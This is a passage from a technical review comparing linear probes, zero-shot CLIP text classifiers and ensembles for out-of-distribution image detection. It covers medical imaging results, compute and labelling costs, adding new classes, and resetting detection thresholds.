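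The earlier two-feature example shows how this can happen. The prompts there differ only in the first feature, but the trained layer also uses the second because the two vary together in the training photographs. Suppose the first feature represents a cat's shape and the second its fur. A pencil drawing of a cat keeps the shape but loses most of the fur, while a fox somewhat resembles a cat in both.

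| Image | Features | "Cat" score from text | "Cat" score from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | (1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Pencil drawing of a cat | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| Photograph of a fox (OOD) | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.6 | 3 |

Both classifiers rank the cat photograph above the fox, and the trained layer separates them by a wider margin. But the trained layer ranks the cat drawing below the fox. It still labels the drawing "cat" rather than "dog", so its accuracy doesn't drop. The extra feature that helps it reject OOD photographs also makes known classes in a new style look OOD.

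CLIP's text encoder presumably depends less on any one style because it learned from captions of drawings, toys and sculptures as well as photographs. The measured results match the example in that the probe is still the most accurate of the three classifiers when styles change, but the worst at detection. Even the ResNet-18 had a higher near-OOD AUROC than the probe (63.91% against 60.40%), although its accuracy was 13 points lower.

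### Averaging three classifiers

Since each classifier does badly in different settings, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues combined them in an ensemble called COOkeD. It averages the class probabilities of the end-to-end network, the probe and the text classifier:

$$p(k)=\tfrac13\big(p_{\text{network}}(k)+p_{\text{probe}}(k)+p_{\text{text}}(k)\big).$$

An OOD score such as MSP or entropy is then computed from the averaged probabilities, so an image looks more OOD when the classifiers disagree. For example, if three classifiers give an image the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.15, 0.7), their MSPs average 0.8. But each classifier favours a different class, so the averaged probabilities are (0.38, 0.33, 0.28), with an MSP of only 0.38. In the experiments, averaging the three MSPs instead of the probabilities consistently gave the worst detection.

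The table compares the ensemble with the probe and with the best of the three classifiers in each setting. All figures are near-OOD AUROC with MSP, in percent.

| ID setting | Probe | Best single classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 96.32 | 96.32 (probe) | 94.30 |
| Textures | 80.74 | 80.74 (probe) | 77.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.90 | 83.16 (network) | 84.32 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy labels | 74.55 | 74.55 (probe) | 78.00 |
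| ImageNet | 76.92 | 77.66 (network) | 82.22 |
| ImageNet, changed styles | 60.40 | 66.17 (text) | 68.12 |

The ensemble was also more accurate than any single classifier in all six settings. Its near-OOD AUROC was lower than the probe's only on satellite images and textures, where the text classifier trailed the probe by the most. The ensemble weights its classifiers equally, so a poor one affects the result as much as a good one. On textures, the probe alone also had the best AUROC averaged over near and far OOD, at 88.71%, and it trains far fewer parameters than the ensemble.

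Adding the probe to an ensemble doesn't always improve detection. With ViT-B/16 and changed image styles, an ensemble of the ResNet-18 and the text classifier had an average AUROC of 70.14%, and adding the probe lowered it to 68.70%. With ViT-L/14, adding the probe helped slightly.

Part of COOkeD's advantage comes from averaging several classifiers. On ordinary ImageNet, a combination of three end-to-end networks without CLIP had an average AUROC of 84.00%, about the same as COOkeD's 84.08%. With noisy labels on CIFAR-100, the three networks had a higher AUROC than COOkeD (85.03% against 84.04%) but were 5 points less accurate. CLIP made a clearer difference with changed image styles, where COOkeD was 4.7 points more accurate than the three networks and had an AUROC 1.7 points higher.

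### Medical images

Medical studies often define the task differently. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou et al., 2025) counts covariate shift as OOD, because a model built for X-rays shouldn't diagnose a CT scan even if the disease is the same. Under this definition, it is correct for a detector to react to changes in style.

Text similarities often miss such changes. *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka et al., 2026) reports that covariate-shifted medical images look like ID images after the softmax but lie in a different region of the embedding space. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur et al., 2026) tested chest X-rays, with adults as ID and children as covariate shift. Using UniMed-CLIP, a medical version of CLIP, MCM had an AUROC of 46.76% with two prompts and 78.43% with eight, while the Mahalanobis distance on the image features reached 99.97%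 without any labels.

The same two methods did worse on unseen diseases, reaching only 54% and 62% on X-rays with findings other than pneumonia. Islam and colleagues also report a near-OOD AUROC of 47.25% for MCM on pathology images, against 80.48% for the Mahalanobis distance. This comparison is unfair to MCM, which relies on text prompts, because the ID images all belonged to a single class, described by ten synonymous prompts. A softmax over synonyms measures which wording fits best and can't show whether the class is present.

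Ju and colleagues tested MCM on three medical models with two ID classes each, such as healthy eyes and eyes with diabetic retinopathy. Its AUROC on other diseases was 54% to 56%, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points for 300 ID and 300 OOD images. CoOp, trained on 50 images per class, reached 67% to 76%. But adding descriptions of features such as lesion shape to the prompts raised MCM to between 63% and 71%, most of CoOp's gain, without any training images.

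Higher classification accuracy again didn't mean better far-OOD detection. The general-purpose CLIP model failed to classify the medical images but separated them from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 99%. With MCM, the three medical models reached only 52% to 76%, although they classified the medical images much better.

In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a text classifier did much better than a classifier trained on the same embeddings. The ID classes were two types of lung cancer, and the encoder, TITAN, had learned from pathology slides and their reports. With both classifiers scored by maximum logit, AUROC on six OOD datasets was 90.5% to 99.96% for the text classifier and 76.8% to 85.6% for the trained one.

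This trained classifier was a ResNet-18 applied to the embeddings, not a linear probe, so the result may not hold for probes. But a probe could have the same problem, because training it to separate two lung cancers does little to make it represent what they have in common. The text embeddings both describe lung cancer, and the maximum logit keeps that shared information. Scoring the trained network by Mahalanobis distance raised its AUROC to between 91% and 95% on five of the datasets, about the same as scoring with the text embeddings.

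Kahya and colleagues also averaged each class's text embedding with the embedding of a single labelled slide. On breast cancer slides from one of the collections, this gave an AUROC of 95.1%, compared with 91.1% for text alone and 91.4% for the slide alone. None of these medical studies compares text prompts with a linear probe on the same encoder.

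## What a probe costs to train and to change

Labelled images usually cost far more than computation when training a linear probe, and each added class requires new ones. For example, a company that deploys an OOD detector for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and later adds ten more would need labelled images for those ten.

### Computation and storage

With ViT-B/16's 512-dimensional embeddings, the probe's 512,000 weights and 1,000 biases take up about 2 MB at four bytes each. Ming and colleagues argue that trained detectors need additional computation and storage for every new task. The storage matters for full fine-tuning, which produces a separate copy of the encoder for each task, but hardly matters for probes, which can all share one encoder.

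Most of a probe's computation goes into encoding the training images. Adaloglou and colleagues measured how many images a single GPU encodes per second, and these speeds give a rough time for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images:

| Encoder | Images per second | One pass over ImageNet | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1,382 | 15 minutes | 26 hours |
| ViT-H/14 | 183 | 1.9 hours | 8 days |
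| ViT-G/14 | 78 | 4.6 hours | 19 days |

One pass is enough if the embeddings are stored, because a frozen encoder always gives the same image the same embedding. For ViT-B/16 they take up 1.28 million × 512 × 4 bytes, or about 2.6 GB. (Training on randomly cropped or flipped images would need a new pass for each altered version.)

Training the linear layer takes far less compute than encoding the images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained theirs for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, and Adaloglou and colleagues trained theirs for 100. An epoch takes about 4 × 1.28 million × 512 × 1,000 = 2.6 trillion arithmetic operations, half for the logits and half for the gradient. According to *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023), the smaller ViT-B/32 needs 141 billion operations to encode 16 images, so encoding all of ImageNet would take about 11,000 trillion. Training for 100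 epochs adds about 2% to that.

The zero-shot classifier needs to encode each prompt only once, and Radford and colleagues store the encodings and reuse them for every image. Encoding 16 prompts with ViT-B/32's text encoder takes 95 billion operations, so encoding the 1,000 class prompts takes as much computation as encoding about 670 images. With 80 templates per class, it would take as much as encoding 54,000 images, or 4% of ImageNet.

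### Labels

A probe trained on all of ImageNet also needs 1.28 million labels. The dataset comes with these labels, so experiments that use it don't include the labelling time. At an assumed five seconds per image, labelling would take one person about 1,800 hours, compared with 15 minutes for encoding. Even at half a second per image, it would take about 180 hours.

Labelling sixteen images per class would take 22 hours at the slower rate, although with so few it may be better to add them to the text classifier than to train a probe. Pseudo-label probing removes the labelling, but someone still has to collect images that mostly show the known classes. For a rare animal or an uncommon disease, finding the images may be harder than labelling them.

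### The cost of each test image

Once the text embeddings are stored, the linear probe and the zero-shot classifier take almost the same computation to run. Both encode the image and multiply its embedding by a matrix with one row per class. For 16 images and 1,000 classes, *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* gives 141 billion operations for the encoding and 0.016 billion for the multiplication. The probe also adds 1,000 biases per image, which is negligible. The text encoder isn't needed again until the class list changes.

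Some more elaborate detectors also add little computation. NegLabel's 10,000 extra words make the matrix eleven times as large, but the multiplication still takes only about 0.1% as many operations as encoding the image. Comparing each test image with all 1.28 million stored training embeddings takes much more computation, about 1.3 billion operations per image, or 15% of what ViT-B/32's image encoder uses. It also requires keeping the 2.6 GB of embeddings available.

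Encoding text takes much more computation when the prompts depend on the test image. The prompt-learning method CoCoOp adjusts its prompts to each image, so it can't reuse stored class embeddings. With 1,000 classes, it has to encode 1,000 prompts per image, which by the figures above takes about 670 times as much computation as encoding the image itself.

### Adding ten classes

The text classifier needs ten new prompts, and encoding all ten takes about as much compute as encoding seven images. The prompt embeddings become ten new rows of the matrix, and the other 1,000 rows stay the same.

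The probe needs labelled images of the new classes. At ImageNet's usual 1,280 per class, ten new classes require 12,800 images, which ViT-B/16 encodes in about nine seconds. The simplest way to update the probe is to retrain the whole layer on the old and new embeddings. This takes little compute if the company kept the old embeddings and their labels. If it didn't, it has to encode the old images again, and if it no longer has those either, it can't retrain the layer properly.

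Demirel and colleagues write that a probe reduces flexibility because it needs additional training. Training on stored embeddings is a small obstacle, though, compared with getting the labelled images.

Could one keep the old rows and train only the ten new ones? Training them on images of the new classes alone would fail. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the total probability that the softmax gives to the old classes for one of these images. If we add $c$ to the biases of all ten new classes, the cross-entropy $L$ changes at the rate

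$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}=-P_{\text{old}},$$

which is always negative. Training can therefore always lower the loss by raising the new biases further. Without a penalty or an early stop, the probe would end up assigning almost every image to a new class.

Including the stored embeddings of the old classes solves this problem, because every old image pushes the new logits down. This requires training only 5,130 numbers, but the old rows can't adapt to the new classes. ImageNet has a class for timber wolves and none for jackals, so the "timber wolf" row may give jackals a high logit. A new "jackal" row has to produce a higher logit than the wolf row on jackals and a lower one on wolves, while also separating jackals from the other 1,008 classes. Retraining the whole layer would let the wolf row change as well.

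Training only the new rows also saves little, since it needs the same labelled images and full training already took little compute. Its main advantage is that it leaves the boundaries between old classes unchanged, which may matter to a company that has already tested them. The detection studies discussed here don't compare the two approaches.

One can't simply add text embeddings to a finished probe as new classes either. An image's similarity to an unrelated prompt averages about 0.17, which becomes a logit of about 17 at CLIP's temperature. The logits of a regularised probe average about zero, so the probe would probably assign most images to the new classes. Subtracting the average prompt embedding from the new ones and rescaling them might fix this, but choosing the scale would again require images.

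### What new names do to old classes

Adding a class by name is easy, but it can make the text classifier worse on the classes it already had. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured this on CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five. When ViT-B/32 chose among only the five insect classes, it classified 81.2% of insect images correctly. Adding the names of the other 95 classes reduced its accuracy on the same images to 57.0%.

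The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the classes. When Ren and colleagues added the other groups, accuracy fell by an average of 21 points for medium-sized mammals but by half a point for flowers. They also found that adding three names chosen to cause confusion could severely reduce accuracy. They attribute the errors mainly to competition between similar text embeddings, because the new names matched their own images well enough.

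Ren and colleagues left linear probes out of this test because a probe has a fixed set of class vectors and isn't suited to a growing list of classes. Their results therefore don't show that a retrained probe would lose less. Any classifier has more chances to make a mistake when it has more classes to choose from.

The detector won't necessarily catch these errors. An image of an old class that now matches a new name better is still ID, so accepting it is correct even though its predicted label is wrong. Classification accuracy on the old classes needs a separate check after every change to the list of class names.

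Changing the class list can also affect the negative labels. If "fern" was one of NegLabel's words and the company adds ferns as a class, the word counts against fern images that the system should now accept. Running the selection again may not remove it, because NegLabel can keep a word that is very close to only a few classes. The company should check the negative labels against the new class names.

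### Setting the threshold again

Even the text classifier needs ID images to set a threshold that accepts 95% of them. These images don't need class labels, as long as someone has confirmed that they belong to the known classes. With $n$ random ID images, the true acceptance rate typically misses the target by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{n}}.$$

The error is 2.2 percentage points for 100 images and 0.7 for 1,000. Demirel and colleagues used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which reduces it to 0.1 points. The formula assumes that the images resemble those the detector will receive in use, and ImageNet photographs may not.

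Setting a probe's threshold requires images that were not used to train it. The probe usually gives its training images higher scores than new ones, so a threshold set on the training images would reject too many new ID images.

Both classifiers need a new threshold when the class list changes. At temperature 1, MCM depends on the maximum similarity minus the mean, but it is also roughly proportional to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Going from 1,000 to 1,010 classes lowers a typical image's score by about 1%, even if its similarities hardly change. This matters because MCM scores lie very close together. If the old threshold accepted images whose maximum similarity exceeded the mean by at least 0.100, the same threshold would require 0.109 with 1,010 classes. ImageNet and iNaturalist images differ by only about 0.05 on average on this measure, so the increase is nearly a fifth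 of the difference the detector relies on.

Multiplying MCM by $K$ removes most of this shift without changing how the images rank, but it doesn't correct for new classes that compete with old ones. Adding rows to a probe while keeping the old ones can only raise the energy score, because every row adds a positive term to the sum. Retraining the whole layer can raise or lower the scores.

A classifier can also fail on the new classes and still have an overall acceptance rate of 95%. If all 1,010 classes were equally common, rejecting every image of the ten new ones would lower the overall rate by only about one percentage point. The company therefore needs some labelled images of the new classes to test even a text classifier, though a few dozen per class would probably reveal a serious problem.

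CLIPN avoids setting a threshold on ID images. Its "no" prompts give each class $j$ a probability $p_j^{\text{no}}$ that the image doesn't show that class. If $p_j$ is the ordinary softmax probability, one of its two rules calculates the probability of an unknown class as

$$p_{\text{unknown}}=1-\sum_j(1-p_j^{\text{no}})\,p_j$$

and rejects the image if this exceeds the largest $p_j$. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the rule wrongly accepted 45 images, compared with 171 for MSP at a threshold of 0.9 and 666 at 0.5. But these counts don't include how many ID images each rule rejected, so CLIPN's rule may simply be stricter. A fixed rule also gives the company no direct control over that number. Training CLIPN's second text encoder also took ten epochs, although once its "no" embeddings are stored, running it costs almost nothing extra.

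### Detection as the class list grows

Ming and colleagues tested zero-shot MCM with CLIP-B on ImageNet and three of its subsets. The figures are percentages averaged over the four usual OOD datasets.

| ID dataset | How they chose the classes | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | To resemble CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 99.78 |
| ImageNet-20 | Related to the classes in ImageNet-10 | 2.60 | 99.32 |
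| ImageNet-100 | At random | 32.58 | 94.48 |
| ImageNet-1k | All classes | 42.74 | 90.77 |

Detection gets much worse down the table, but the datasets differ in content as well as size. The two smallest contain mainly animals and vehicles, which are easy to tell from plants, scenes and textures. ImageNet-100 also includes a random selection of other objects. Other datasets of similar size show how much content matters. Food-101 has one more class than ImageNet-100, but its FPR95 was 1.86%, and CUB-200, which covers 200 bird species, had an FPR95 of 7.09%.

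Comparing ImageNet-100 with the full dataset is the cleanest test, because ImageNet-100 is a random sample and should have roughly the same mix of classes. Using ten times as many classes raised the average FPR95 by 10 points. The increase was 13 points on iNaturalist and 17 on Textures, but only 1 on SUN. Contamination probably explains some of the increase, since a photograph is more likely to contain a known object when the list of known objects is longer. It can't explain much of the rise on iNaturalist, where few images contain any ImageNet object.

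A simple model shows why more classes should make detection harder. Suppose an OOD image's similarities to the class prompts are independent and normally distributed. The highest similarity is then on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with 100 classes, and 3.2 with 1,000. An ID image's similarity to its correct class doesn't rise with the number of classes, so the OOD image looks more like an ID one. Going from 1,000 to 1,010 classes raises the OOD image's highest similarity by only about 0.003 standard deviations, so ten more classes should hardly affect detection in general, unless some of them resemble the OOD images the detector encounters.

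Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used the same OOD datasets for both class lists and found that MCM's near-OOD AUROC was almost 16 points lower with all 1,000 ImageNet classes than with ImageNet-200. AUROC was also lower with the longer list for trained networks that don't use CLIP. With MSP, a ResNet-18 trained on the 200 classes reached 83.34%, while a larger ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 reached 76.02%. Because these networks differ in size, their decline is hard to compare with MCM's. Training probes on random ImageNet subsets of increasing size and comparing them with MCM on the same images could show whether a long class list hurts probes less than text prompts.
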